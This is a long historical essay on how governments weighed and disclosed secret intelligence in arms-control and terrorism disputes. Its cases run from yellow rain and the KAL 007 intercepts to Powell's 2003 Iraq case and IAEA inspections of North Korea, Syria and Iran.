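Starting in November 1983, a joint Defense and State Department team spent three years in Thailand checking the refugees' stories. It re-interviewed refugees, and one man who had claimed to see attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. A former resistance leader who had lived for years on the slopes of Phu Bia, where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, said he had never seen one. In seven months the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them.

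The team's work also weakened the secret evidence. Haig had written that intelligence showed military activity at the time and place of every reported lethal attack. But when the team questioned three neighbouring families from one village, the families could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. One woman said aircraft had flown over her village every two or three days. Where flights were that frequent, almost any date a refugee gave would have matched a military flight.

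In November 1985 the team told Washington that its information on yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support a conclusion. The government never acknowledged this in public, and it repeated the toxin charge in its 1987 report to Congress (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*). Outsiders learned of the team's doubts only by requesting its telegrams under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials had withheld findings that cast doubt on the charge while asking the public to trust evidence they could not show.

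### What survives of the charge

The discovery that the yellow spots came from bees neither confirms nor refutes the allegations about Soviet troops in Afghanistan. Haig had no positive samples from there, so he relied largely on defectors and on the symptoms that victims described. In November 1982 his successor, George Shultz, added that T-2 had been found on a Soviet gas mask from Afghanistan. Meselson and Robinson also discuss this claim. The 1984 finding had also accused the Soviet Union of keeping a biological weapons programme, and Russian leaders later admitted that it had one. That admission makes the toxin charge more plausible, but it does not show that anyone used toxins in Laos.

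Katz and Singer (2022), in *Yellow Rain*, point out that people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan described similar attacks and symptoms, which raised suspicions of a common weapon. Other defenders of the Hmong accounts say the question deserves more investigation and that critics have been too quick to call the charge discredited. American military intelligence analysts argued that the joint team had arrived too late to find any attacks, because they had largely stopped by 1983.

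Meselson and Robinson reply that the symptoms varied widely from person to person and that disease, smoke and explosions could have caused them. They accept that soldiers used riot-control agents. Their argument is stronger against the toxin charge than against the use of any chemicals at all. The refugees' mistake about the yellow spots makes their other testimony less reliable, but some refugees could still have been describing real attacks with something other than toxins.

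It is now very hard to find out whether the yellow rain accusation was true. A sceptic could visit the radar years after the accusation and still see which way it faced, but an aerial attack on a remote village leaves little to inspect, and the governments concerned kept investigators away while evidence might still have remained. The intercepts or informants behind Haig's "sensitive information" might have made up for the lack of physical evidence if they were as good as he implied. But the CIA did not approve the release of the key judgments from its secret 1982 estimate, *Use of Toxins and Other Lethal Chemicals in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*, until December 2010.

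## Intercepted conversations made public: 1983, 1986 and 2003

Alexander Haig never published the "sensitive information" behind the toxin charge. The same administration revealed intercepted communications in two other disputes, over a Korean airliner in 1983 and a bombing in Berlin in 1986. Colin Powell, a later secretary of state, did the same over Iraq in 2003. The first two cases are relevant, although they were not arms control violations, because the historian of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, later recorded the damage each release did.

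### Why a quotation costs more than a picture

A satellite photograph often shows something the accused cannot move, such as the Krasnoyarsk radar, but people who learn that someone is listening can stop talking.

The sender of an intercepted message can match a published quotation to his own copy and learn when he sent it, on which circuit and in which cipher. A paraphrase may help him almost as much, because an embassy sends few messages about bombings in any one week.

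The damage from publishing an intercept depends on how the message was sent. Anyone with a receiver in range can hear a pilot talking on an open radio channel, and his commanders know it. But a government that enciphers a message believes that outsiders cannot read it. If a foreign leader quotes the message, the government learns that its cipher has failed and that every other message sent in it may be exposed. It can then order its embassies to stop using the cipher within days.

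An intercept can show what someone knew, ordered or intended, which a photograph rarely can. But outsiders have to trust the accuser about who is speaking, what the words mean in translation, and what people said in conversations the accuser has kept secret.

### 1983: the pilot over Sakhalin

Early on 1 September 1983, Japanese time, Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed over Soviet territory on its way from New York to Seoul with 269 people on board. A Soviet Su-15 fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin. Moscow first said only that an unidentified plane had ignored warnings and flown on towards the Sea of Japan.

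Japanese and American listening posts stood across the street from each other at Wakkanai, on Japan's northern tip, and both had recorded the pilot. The Japanese recording was clearer, according to an NSA article that The Intercept published as *The KAL 007 Shootdown* (2017), but the Americans needed Japanese permission to use it. Once they had permission, the head of the American post collected the tapes. According to the NSA's official history, they were then flown in stages to the agency's headquarters in Maryland, arriving on the evening of 2 September.

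President Reagan played part of the recording on television three days later. According to the Reagan Library's text of the address, he said that Japanese ground sites had made the recording and had picked up only the pilots, so listeners would have to infer the ground controllers' orders from the pilots' replies.

On 6 September Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, played 50 minutes of the pilots' radio traffic to the Security Council while screens displayed the Russian words and an English translation. The UN's interpreters could not make out the voices, so they worked from the American delegation's transcript, according to a footnote in the official record, the UN Security Council's *2471st Meeting* (1983). Delegates therefore heard the accuser's reading of the tape, although Kirkpatrick offered a clearer copy to any mission that wanted to check it.

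The tape was strong evidence for the main charge, that a Soviet pilot had shot down the airliner. The pilot reported that he had launched his missiles and that the target was destroyed. He also reported several times that the aircraft's lights were on, which contradicted the Soviet claim that it had flown without them. The Soviet government admitted the shootdown that day.

### The missing cannon bursts

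Kirkpatrick also drew conclusions from what the pilot had not said. The Soviet news agency TASS had claimed that a Soviet aircraft fired warning shots with tracer shells. She told the Council that the pilot had mentioned no warning shots, only missiles.

Three days later Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, told a televised press conference that the pilot had fired his cannon. An NSA linguist who had worked on the tapes was listening, and he recognised Ogarkov's Russian words as the ones he had been unable to transcribe through a burst of static. The NSA then corrected the translation to show the pilot saying "I am firing cannon bursts" about five and a half minutes before he launched the missiles.

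The correction supported one part of the Soviet account, but it did not show that the airliner's crew could have seen the shells or understood them as a warning. The NSA's history still judges that the Soviet pilot never concerned himself with warning or identifying the plane, and it describes the US embarrassment as temporary. By then Moscow had damaged its own credibility much more by denying for several days that it had shot the plane down.

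The mistake shows a general weakness of intercepts as proof. Static can hide a sentence, so a poor recording of one side of a conversation cannot establish that something was never said. Kirkpatrick's claims were well supported when she relied on words that the linguists could hear, because static is unlikely to create the words "the target is destroyed".

### What the Americans did not play

The Americans had another intercept that complicated their case. On the afternoon of the shootdown, listeners at Wakkanai overheard two men at a Soviet anti-aircraft unit on Sakhalin. One said that Soviet fighters had shot down an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane, but then added that, according to the pilots, it had been a passenger plane.

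An RC-135 reconnaissance plane had been flying off Kamchatka that night to watch for a Soviet missile test, and Soviet radar crews first took the airliner for another RC-135. The NSA's history says there is "no question" that ground controllers thought they were tracking a reconnaissance plane. Kirkpatrick told the Council that this explanation was unpersuasive because the real RC-135 had landed more than an hour before the attack. She said only that the pilot had either known he was attacking an airliner or fired without troubling to find out. The second possibility fits the evidence. Other members of the administration went further and insisted that the Soviets could not have mistaken a Boeing 747 for the smaller reconnaissance plane. The history calls that claim a value judgement and says it was wrong.

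Kirkpatrick had assured the Council that "nothing was cut from this tape". That may well have been true, but the conversation between the two men was not on the tape. An audience that heard it would still have had good reason to condemn the Soviet Union for destroying an unidentified aircraft without checking what it was, but less reason to believe that Soviet commanders knowingly killed 269 civilians. The selection let the United States make a more dramatic accusation at the time, but left it open to the charge of concealing evidence once the rest came out.

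### The bill went to Japan

Playing the tapes barely reduced American access to Soviet communications. Johnson (1999), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, calls the damage "negligible". Soviet officers had known for years that the Americans could hear pilots on that frequency, and fighter pilots still had to talk to the ground. Censors removed this assessment from an earlier release of Johnson's history, and it did not become public until 2024.

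White House officials kept leaking after the tapes were released, and these leaks were more dangerous than the release itself. Johnson thinks some of them may have done substantial damage because they drew on a more sensitive class of intercepts. On 21 September William Casey, the director of central intelligence, ordered everyone to "circle the wagons and stop talking", with little success.

The affair also harmed Japan. Its signals intelligence service was very private, and the affair made its work and its partnership with the NSA public knowledge. The White House spokesman even attributed a delay in releasing the tapes to the difficulty of working through Japanese. Afterwards, the Japanese service received instructions that restricted its help in similar cases. According to The Intercept's document, this strained the relationship at least until the end of the Cold War. A government that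 considers only how it would have to adapt its own work can miss this kind of loss, because the next recording it needs may belong to an ally that is no longer willing to help.

### 1986: three messages from East Berlin

Early on Saturday 5 April 1986, a bomb exploded in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. It killed an American sergeant and a Turkish woman that night and injured 230 people. The United States based its accusation against Libya on three enciphered messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin, which Libya called a People's Bureau.

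| Date of the message | What it said | What Reagan told the public on 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Attack Americans | Tripoli ordered an attack on Americans |
| 4 April | Watch for results tomorrow morning | The bureau alerted Tripoli that the attack would come the next morning |
| 5 April | The operation succeeded, and nobody could trace it to Libya | The bureau reported a great success |

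The first two intercepted messages were too vague to stop the bombing. NSA linguists decrypted and translated the third within hours, and called it the "smoking gun". Nine days later, Reagan announced on television that American aircraft had struck Libya. He called the evidence direct, precise and irrefutable. To support this, he gave the date, route and substance of each message.

Reagan did not play a recording or read out a text, but this did very little to protect the source, because Libyan officials could match his three descriptions with three messages in their own files. He also offered no other explanation for how he knew. The NSA's history compares the speech unfavourably with practice in the Second World War, when commanders who acted on intercepts arranged a plausible cover story, such as a patrol plane that might have spotted the target.

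The president sent envoys to describe the intelligence orally to European leaders in private. Time's *Hitting the Source* reports that the messages eventually convinced initial sceptics such as the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl. Some German officials continued to say publicly that there was no evidence against Libya. The envoys could give the leaders details that the public did not get, so it isn't clear how much the speech added to what the envoys had achieved.

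The intercepts were less useful in court. German prosecutors held Yasser Chraidi, whom the NSA's history describes as the mastermind, but at first lacked evidence tying him to the bomb. A Berlin court convicted him and three others in 2001, after an accomplice's account and the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, became available.

### Did Libya change its ciphers?

On 18 April, four days after the speech, Tripoli ordered its posts abroad to stop sending enciphered messages, according to the NSA's history. Johnson writes that the source "dried up (at least temporarily)".

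This is good evidence that Libya reacted, because the order was specific and addressed the weakness that the speech had exposed. Johnson wrote for readers with security clearances and could consult the agency's files, so he had little need to impress the public. But he shared the agency's dislike of White House disclosures, and his book was not an official statement of the agency's views.

The evidence that Reagan's speech caused the change is weaker. On 7 April, a week before he spoke, *U.S. News & World Report* had already indicated that the Americans were reading Libyan messages. The *Financial Times* reported on 17 April that the NSA had broken them. The United States had also just bombed Libya, which might have led any government to review its security. The Libyans could have been reacting to any or all of these.

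How long the loss lasted is also unclear. Johnson's "at least temporarily" leaves open whether the NSA regained access, and the government blacked out nearby lines when it declassified the history in 2024. A government that stops using enciphered messages must send instructions by courier or not at all, so Libya had good reason to resume once it had a cipher it trusted.

Intel Today's *On This Day* (2024), a blog that disputes Libya's guilt, cites a *Washington Post* report that Reagan appeared to have put the Crypto AG operation at risk with the speech. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to many governments, and the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Other customers who concluded that Libya's machines were rigged might have started to doubt their own. The company stayed in business for decades, so the operation survived whatever suspicion the speech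 aroused.

On 27 March the State Department had privately warned an East German envoy that Libyans were planning an attack in West Berlin. Libyan and East German officials had met only the day before, and according to the Stasi's files, the timing convinced the East Germans that the Americans had an agent in the group planning the attack. American officials later said there was no such agent. The East Germans' mistake protected the cipher for a few more weeks, but it could have led to the arrest of someone who had never spoken to the Americans.

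The NSA responded by restricting access within the government to its reports on terrorism. It put them in a new secrecy category, Spectre, and at first delivered them only on paper to named officials. The State Department and White House staff complained that the reports came too slowly, and the agency had to relax the rules. Some officials considered prosecuting the press.

Two years later the public learned of an intercept about Iraq's use of poison gas against its Kurdish population, a subject closer to arms control. Johnson lists its exposure among the cases in which policymakers valued the diplomatic gain more than the source.

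### 2003: Powell's case against Iraq

On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that Iraq was violating resolution 1441. The Council had adopted the resolution unanimously the previous November, giving Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and to declare all its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Under its terms, a false declaration combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further "material breach". Powell could therefore argue that Iraq was in breach by showing that it was hiding things, even where he could not show the weapons.

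Powell and his staff spent several days at CIA headquarters deciding what to use. They set aside a draft from the White House and went through the intelligence line by line with the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, who later sat behind Powell in the Security Council. The agencies had to agree to release recordings and images they would normally have kept secret. Analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau read the drafts and marked dozens of claims as weak or unsupported. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on the prewar intelligence shows that Powell's team removed many of these claims but kept others.

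Reviewers had to determine whether a disclosure would harm a source and whether the claim was true. They could decide that an intercept was safe to release without establishing that the claim was true.

### Three genuine recordings

Powell played three conversations between Iraqi officers. In the first, recorded just before UN inspectors returned to Iraq, two officers worried about a "modified vehicle" and one said they had evacuated everything. In the second, an officer at headquarters told another in the field to look for forbidden ammunition. In the third, an officer dictated an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Powell said the three conversations together showed a policy of hiding banned weapons from the inspectors.

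Powell's summary of the second conversation went beyond the translation that the State Department released. In the translation, headquarters had sent a message to inspect the scrap and abandoned areas, but Powell said the message was to clean them out and make sure that nothing was there. His wording made what could be an order to comply with the resolution sound like an order to destroy evidence.

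Historians working for the US military later studied captured Iraqi records and interviewed senior Iraqis. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray concluded that the instruction about nerve agents had been part of a real effort to comply. Saddam Hussein's government wanted to remove any leftover trace, on the ground or in its paperwork, that could give the Americans an excuse to attack. American analysts, who had spent a decade catching Iraq in lies, took the order as further deception.

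Nothing suggests that the recordings were fakes. Playing them in full could not have cleared up the ambiguity, because a country hiding chemical weapons and a country checking for old ones may give very similar orders. Inspectors who visited the scrap areas could have helped tell the two apart.

The satellite photographs had the same problem. Powell showed bunkers at a munitions depot at Taji, north of Baghdad, and said a nearby truck was a decontamination vehicle, a sign of chemical weapons. A later picture showed the bunkers without the truck, and he said Iraq had cleaned up before the inspectors came. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Council that month that the two pictures were taken weeks apart and that the movements could have been routine. As with the missile trailers in 1962, the Council could see the truck but had to rely on interpreters to explain what it was for,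 and this time the interpreters were wrong.

Powell impressed much of the American press, but France, Russia and China still wanted the inspections to continue. The United States and its allies invaded in March without a second resolution. Losing access to an Iraqi radio channel or telephone line would have mattered less than usual, because war was only six weeks away when Powell spoke and the government that used it was about to fall. In most treaty disputes such a loss matters more, because the accuser normally expects to go on monitoring for years.

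### The informant nobody had questioned

Powell's most vivid charge was that Iraq had laboratories for making biological weapons on trucks and railway wagons. He had no photograph of one, so he showed drawings. These were based mainly on the account of an Iraqi chemical engineer. Powell described him as an eyewitness, now in hiding, who had been present when an accident killed several technicians.

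The informant, codenamed Curveball, was in Germany. German intelligence passed his reports to the Americans but would not let them question him. Only one American intelligence officer had met him before the speech, and that officer doubted his reliability. The Senate committee found that the officer raised his doubts again the day before Powell spoke. A CIA colleague answered that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that other CIA officers remembered warning senior colleagues about Curveball. Tenet and his deputy did not remember any such warning.

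Powell told the Council that other sources supported the account. One was an Iraqi major. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already issued a notice labelling him a fabricator, but analysts who used his reports had missed it.

Secrecy did more harm with the informant Curveball than with the recordings. Delegates could read a translation of the intercepts and argue about it, but they could not ask who Curveball was, how he knew or who had questioned him. Powell did not know how little the Americans had been able to check. The rules that protected Curveball's identity also kept people who might have found the errors in his story from examining it.

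In May 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that two trailers captured in Iraq were the mobile laboratories. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search for the weapons, concluded in 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen, probably for weather balloons. It found no mobile laboratories and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports that year. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made the story up.

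## Giving intelligence to international inspectors: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria

On 4 February 2003, the day before Colin Powell addressed the Security Council, the United States gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) copies of letters in which Niger appeared to agree to sell uranium to Iraq. American intelligence agencies had held copies for about four months. The IAEA's inspectors quickly found mistakes, including a letter dated October 2000 that bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the documents were not authentic.

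The United States handed over the letters, which let an international body test the evidence and report in its own name. As Carnegie and Carson describe the process, an intelligence team may brief a handful of senior officials, who lock any papers the team leaves in a safe. Specialists then compare the claim with other information, and the body can send inspectors to look if it has them.

Governments rarely let international inspectors run their own spies and satellites, because each government fears becoming a target. Inspectors therefore depend on their own measurements and on what governments choose to tell them.

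### Iraq: inspectors who also listened

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest.

Shared intelligence brought an early success in June 1991, when an IAEA team went to two military sites where the Americans believed Iraq was hiding nuclear equipment. At the second, near Fallujah, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to enrich uranium. Iraq admitted to the calutron programme the next month. The inspectors' own photographs proved that Iraq had the equipment, so the United States did not have to publish a satellite picture.

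The United States also lent UNSCOM a U-2, the type of aircraft that had photographed Cuba in 1962. According to *Aerial Surveillance Means*, which appears to give Iraq's account, UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, announced the flights in a letter of 1 August 1991 and said the commission would insist on them if Iraq refused. The loan revealed very little because the U-2 was already well known. But Americans flew the aircraft and processed its film, so each flight for the inspectors also gave the United States new pictures of a country it might bomb.

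Iraq learned to move material out of suspect sites before the inspectors arrived, and UNSCOM began to eavesdrop on the people moving it. Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* reported that an operation called Shake the Tree used commercial scanners to pick up the low-powered radios Iraq used to direct its concealment. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the operation. According to a press report reposted by the Global Policy Forum, Scott Ritter, an American inspector, insisted that the UN was in charge and said that if his team found anything about Saddam Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it". That promise was hard to keep because the office that hid the weapons also protected Saddam.

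By Ritter's account, the United States took over the eavesdropping in April 1998 with the approval of Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler. By July it could listen remotely. The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a device used that year sent its recordings to the National Security Agency (NSA), which passed only some of them back to UNSCOM. The inspectors had gone from receiving American intelligence to helping collect it.

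In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported a second operation, which used UNSCOM's remote-camera system to spy on the Iraqi military. The operation ran without UNSCOM's knowledge and gathered information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. An American official told Gellman that the intelligence agencies had not wanted to rely on a multinational body that might not keep operating as it had.

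American officials confirmed the first operation but not the second. In January they described the intelligence they received as a by-product of the inspections and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). In March a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). Butler, Ekeus and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of the second operation. The evidence for it comes mainly from unnamed officials and documents that outsiders have not seen.

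The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, so the newspaper reports that followed did not end the inspections. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years for its own reasons. But it had also accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and now it could quote American officials in support. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. During those four years, American analysts had to rely more on sources such as Curveball, whose claims inspectors in Iraq might have helped them check.

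UNSCOM had borrowed many of its staff from governments, but the new commission employed its inspectors directly. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence but said he would give none in return. The commission still used American U-2s, but according to UN News' *UN inspectors carry out first U-2 surveillance flights in Iraq* (2003), the aircraft bore UN insignia and flew where the inspectors directed. The commission also hoped to add French and Russian aircraft, which would have given it pictures that did not come from Washington.

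### North Korea: plutonium samples and satellite pictures

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. The treaty bars most members from making nuclear weapons and requires them to accept IAEA inspection, but North Korea did not let inspectors in until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, obtaining about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at its Yongbyon nuclear complex to check this.

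Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into another element, americium-241, in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so any that a laboratory later finds must have formed since then. The share of the plutonium-241 that has decayed after *t* years is

share decayed = 1 − 2^(−t / 14.3)

After one year the share is about 4.7 per cent, and after three years it is about 13.5 per cent. A laboratory can therefore tell plutonium separated in 1991 from plutonium separated in 1989. If North Korea had told the truth, all its samples would have given the same date. They gave several dates, which pointed to at least three rounds of separation.

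The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. Radioactive waste could help inspectors estimate the amount, because its quantity and composition reflect how much fuel a plant has processed. American satellites had photographed two places at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared waste stores. North Korea said they were military sites and refused to let inspectors take samples there.

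In February 1993 the IAEA's 35-government board met in closed session and looked at the American satellite pictures. These showed the North Koreans building at the suspected waste sites and then disguising what they had built. On 25 February the board called on North Korea to accept a special inspection, which goes beyond the places a country has declared. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, complaining that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile country. On 1 April the board found North Korea in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2, with four abstentions.

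The closed meeting kept the pictures out of the newspapers but probably not from North Korea, since any of the 35 delegations could have described them. The United States could hide little about its interest in the two sites by then, because inspectors had to name the places they wanted to visit. North Korea also could not easily move buried waste.

The samples probably did more than the pictures to make the accusation credible. A government that distrusted the United States could dismiss its photographs, but the inspectors had collected the plutonium themselves, from a plant that North Korea admitted using. The pictures then gave them a specific place to look for what was missing.

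Persuading the board did not get the inspectors into the waste sites. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, and its 1994 agreement with the United States put off the inspection for years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, before the sites were inspected. Chen Zak's study for the Washington Institute treats North Korea and Iraq together as the cases that showed the need for stronger inspections, because both were treaty members under full IAEA inspection. A government can still refuse to let inspectors in, even under stronger rules that help them find violations.

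### Syria: a tip that came after the bombs

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria. The United States already had intelligence that it was a nuclear reactor, but told the IAEA nothing for more than seven months. On 24 April 2008 American officials briefed Congress and released a video that included photographs from inside the building. They said North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor, which resembled the one at Yongbyon.

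The next day ElBaradei complained that nobody had given the IAEA the information in time. He also criticised Israel for bombing the building before inspectors could establish what it was. While the building stood, an inspector could have settled the question in one visit, or Syria could have incriminated itself by refusing one.

American officials said they had kept quiet because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate against Israel. That could explain the delay after the raid, but not why they could not have told a few IAEA officials in confidence. Before the raid, if the IAEA had asked to visit the building, Syria would have learned that someone had found it, and Israel would have lost the advantage of surprise. Better security at the IAEA would not have solved this problem, because the agency could not act on the tip without alerting Syria.

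When inspectors reached the site in June 2008, Syria had removed the wreckage, bulldozed earth over the remains and put up a new building. They still found particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria refused to let the inspectors visit three other suspected sites. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. The next month its board found Syria in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

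The particles were evidence the inspectors had gathered themselves, but the IAEA took almost three years after the visit to reach a cautious conclusion. In 2025, after Syria's government had fallen and its successor had promised to cooperate, the agency reported finding uranium particles at another site linked to the reactor.

### Iran: documents that the accused could not examine

In 2004 the United States obtained a large collection of documents about what the IAEA later called "alleged studies". The documents described work on explosives, converting uranium and redesigning the nose of a missile to carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. American officials showed them to the IAEA in 2005. Iran said they were forgeries.

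Iran also complained that it could not properly examine the documents. In May 2008 the IAEA reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. ElBaradei urged the governments that had supplied the documents to let him share more of them. Iran could use the restriction as an excuse to avoid awkward questions, but its complaint was also fair, because the supposed author of a forged letter may be the best placed to notice that the office did not exist or that the date fell on a holiday. However, showing Iran every page might have revealed who had copied the documents.

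The inspectors faced a milder version of the same problem. Hibbs points out in *Intel Inside* (2012) that a government may degrade photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. Confidentiality reduces the need to remove sensitive details, but a government may still withhold some.

#### Could the documents have been planted?

Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA until 2006, sets out the suspicions about the documents in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. He cites the journalist Gareth Porter, who reported that, according to a former German official, German intelligence had obtained them from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exile group that wants to overthrow Iran's government. Jenkins adds that the documents contained errors that nobody had satisfactorily explained.

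Jenkins is also suspicious of the timing. In autumn 2007 ElBaradei was close to settling the other open questions about Iran's programme, which would have left the United States and its allies with less to press Iran on. New information then arrived that seemed to support the documents. Jenkins thinks some governments had a motive to invent it, but concedes there is no proof that anyone did. Motive alone is weak evidence of forgery, since governments that sincerely believed Iran was hiding weapons work had the same reason to look harder for evidence of it.

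In November 2011 the IAEA, under its new director general, Yukiya Amano, made the charge itself in a long annex. It said that it had received information from more than ten countries and had also done its own research, and it judged the material "overall, credible". It concluded that Iran had run an organised programme of weapons-related work until the end of 2003 and that some of the work might have continued. According to Jenkins, this persuaded members of the European Union to adopt harsh sanctions and Asian states to comply with American ones. Many governments might have dismissed the same intelligence if it had come from Washington, but they acted on it when the IAEA endorsed it.

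The number of countries may overstate the number of independent sources. If one service obtains a document and shares it with nine allies, ten governments may report the same thing from a single source. Outsiders could not tell how far this had happened, because the IAEA did not name the sources. Hibbs calls Amano's decision to publish "a calculated risk". Russia objected. Its diplomats had for several years criticised the agency's approach as "intelligence-driven", a play on the agency's phrase "information-driven".

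A year later, the Associated Press received an Iranian graph with calculations about the yield of a nuclear weapon. It said the graph came from officials of a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and debated whether it was genuine. Careful storage cannot prevent this kind of leak, because the governments that supply intelligence keep their own copies and can publish them at any time.

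In December 2015, five months after Iran agreed with six other governments to limit its nuclear programme, the IAEA issued what was meant to be its final assessment. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop technology relevant to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009 and said Iran had not got beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills. The assessment supported the main charge without endorsing every document. The IAEA's board closed the matter that month. The governments on the board wanted the deal to go ahead, which gave them a reason not to press Iran for further answers.

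#### The stolen archive and the swabs

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of an archive on Iran's past weapons work. On 30 April Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed shelves of binders and discs and said that Israel had about 55,000 pages and as many computer files. The display did little further damage to the source, since Iran presumably already knew about the burglary. Most of what he described dated from before 2004, and the IAEA responded by repeating its 2015 conclusions. President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal eight days later.

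Israel also gave the material to the IAEA. The archive alone could not satisfy anyone who suspected Israel of forging the earlier documents, but it contained details that inspectors could check on the ground. In September 2018 Netanyahu publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, and said Iran had stored nuclear material there. Inspectors took samples in February 2019, after the containers had gone, and found particles of processed uranium.

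The IAEA asked to visit other sites it suspected Iran had used years earlier. Iran kept inspectors out of two of them until August 2020, and the inspectors found uranium particles there too. Iran suggested that sabotage might explain the particles. An enemy could in principle contaminate a site, but it would have to contaminate several, using material that matched what the documents described. The agency did not accept Iran's explanations.

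On 31 May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, and that these had been part of an organised programme until the early 2000s. The particles strongly support the charge that Iran hid nuclear work, but they do not prove that every page of the 2004 documents was genuine, because a forger could have mixed false pages with true ones.

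On 12 June the board found Iran in noncompliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its main enrichment sites on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of paving the way for the attack, though the votes do not show that the agency did anything improper. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors then lost track of the country's stock of highly enriched uranium. Another government that fears attack may now expect bombing to follow a noncompliance finding. That would give it a further reason to keep inspectors out, much as Saddam did when he thought inspections would help his enemies.

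### Testing whether protected secrets lead to more sharing

Carnegie and Carson tested whether governments share more intelligence when they trust a body to keep secrets, which individual cases cannot establish. They used new data on intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA, and they studied what they consider every case of nuclear proliferation. The files published with their article include documents from the CIA, the IAEA and American archives.

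In *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of their 2020 book, Carnegie and Carson compare the periods before and after the IAEA's reforms of the early 1990s. Until then the agency had mostly checked what governments told it about themselves. After discovering Iraq's hidden programme, it began to accept intelligence from one member about another and strengthened its protection of what it received. Carnegie and Carson expected governments to share more after the reforms, especially about their rivals, and expected more frequent detection to discourage countries from building secret facilities. They report that sharing increased and the number of suspected facilities fell.

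The evidence is better for the first finding than for the second. The book's table of contents lists 14 countries and the years that Carnegie and Carson studied for each. Eight of the cases, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, end by 1991. Five, including Iran and North Korea, begin before the reforms and end after them. Only the Syrian case begins after the reforms. With so few cases, a few governments that gave up their programmes for unrelated reasons could account for much of the decline in suspected facilities. South Africa, for example, dismantled its bombs as apartheid was ending.

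At the same time, the Cold War ended, which Carnegie and Carson themselves think created the political room for reform, and the agency became more willing to look for hidden sites. Comparing the two periods cannot easily separate the effect of better secrecy from these changes. Sharing should respond more directly to better protection, because an intelligence service that fears a leak has reason to withhold intelligence until that fear eases. But researchers can count only the disclosures that have become known, and may miss some that the IAEA protected well.

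Syria fits the theory less well. The United States could have incriminated a rival by informing a reformed agency, but it waited until after the bombing to do so.

### Who supplies the evidence, and who gets to answer it

*Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, says that the United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country, and that this has brought closer scrutiny of countries such as Iran and less scrutiny of American allies such as Pakistan. Pakistan is a poor comparison, however, because it never joined the NPT, and the IAEA has no general right to search it for undeclared facilities.

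South Korea is a closer match because it is a treaty member and an American ally. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium. The IAEA's board criticised it but did not report it to the Security Council. The experiments were far smaller than Iran's programme and South Korea had disclosed them itself, so the lighter treatment may have been justified. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how many similar cases governments have detected in friendly countries and not disclosed.

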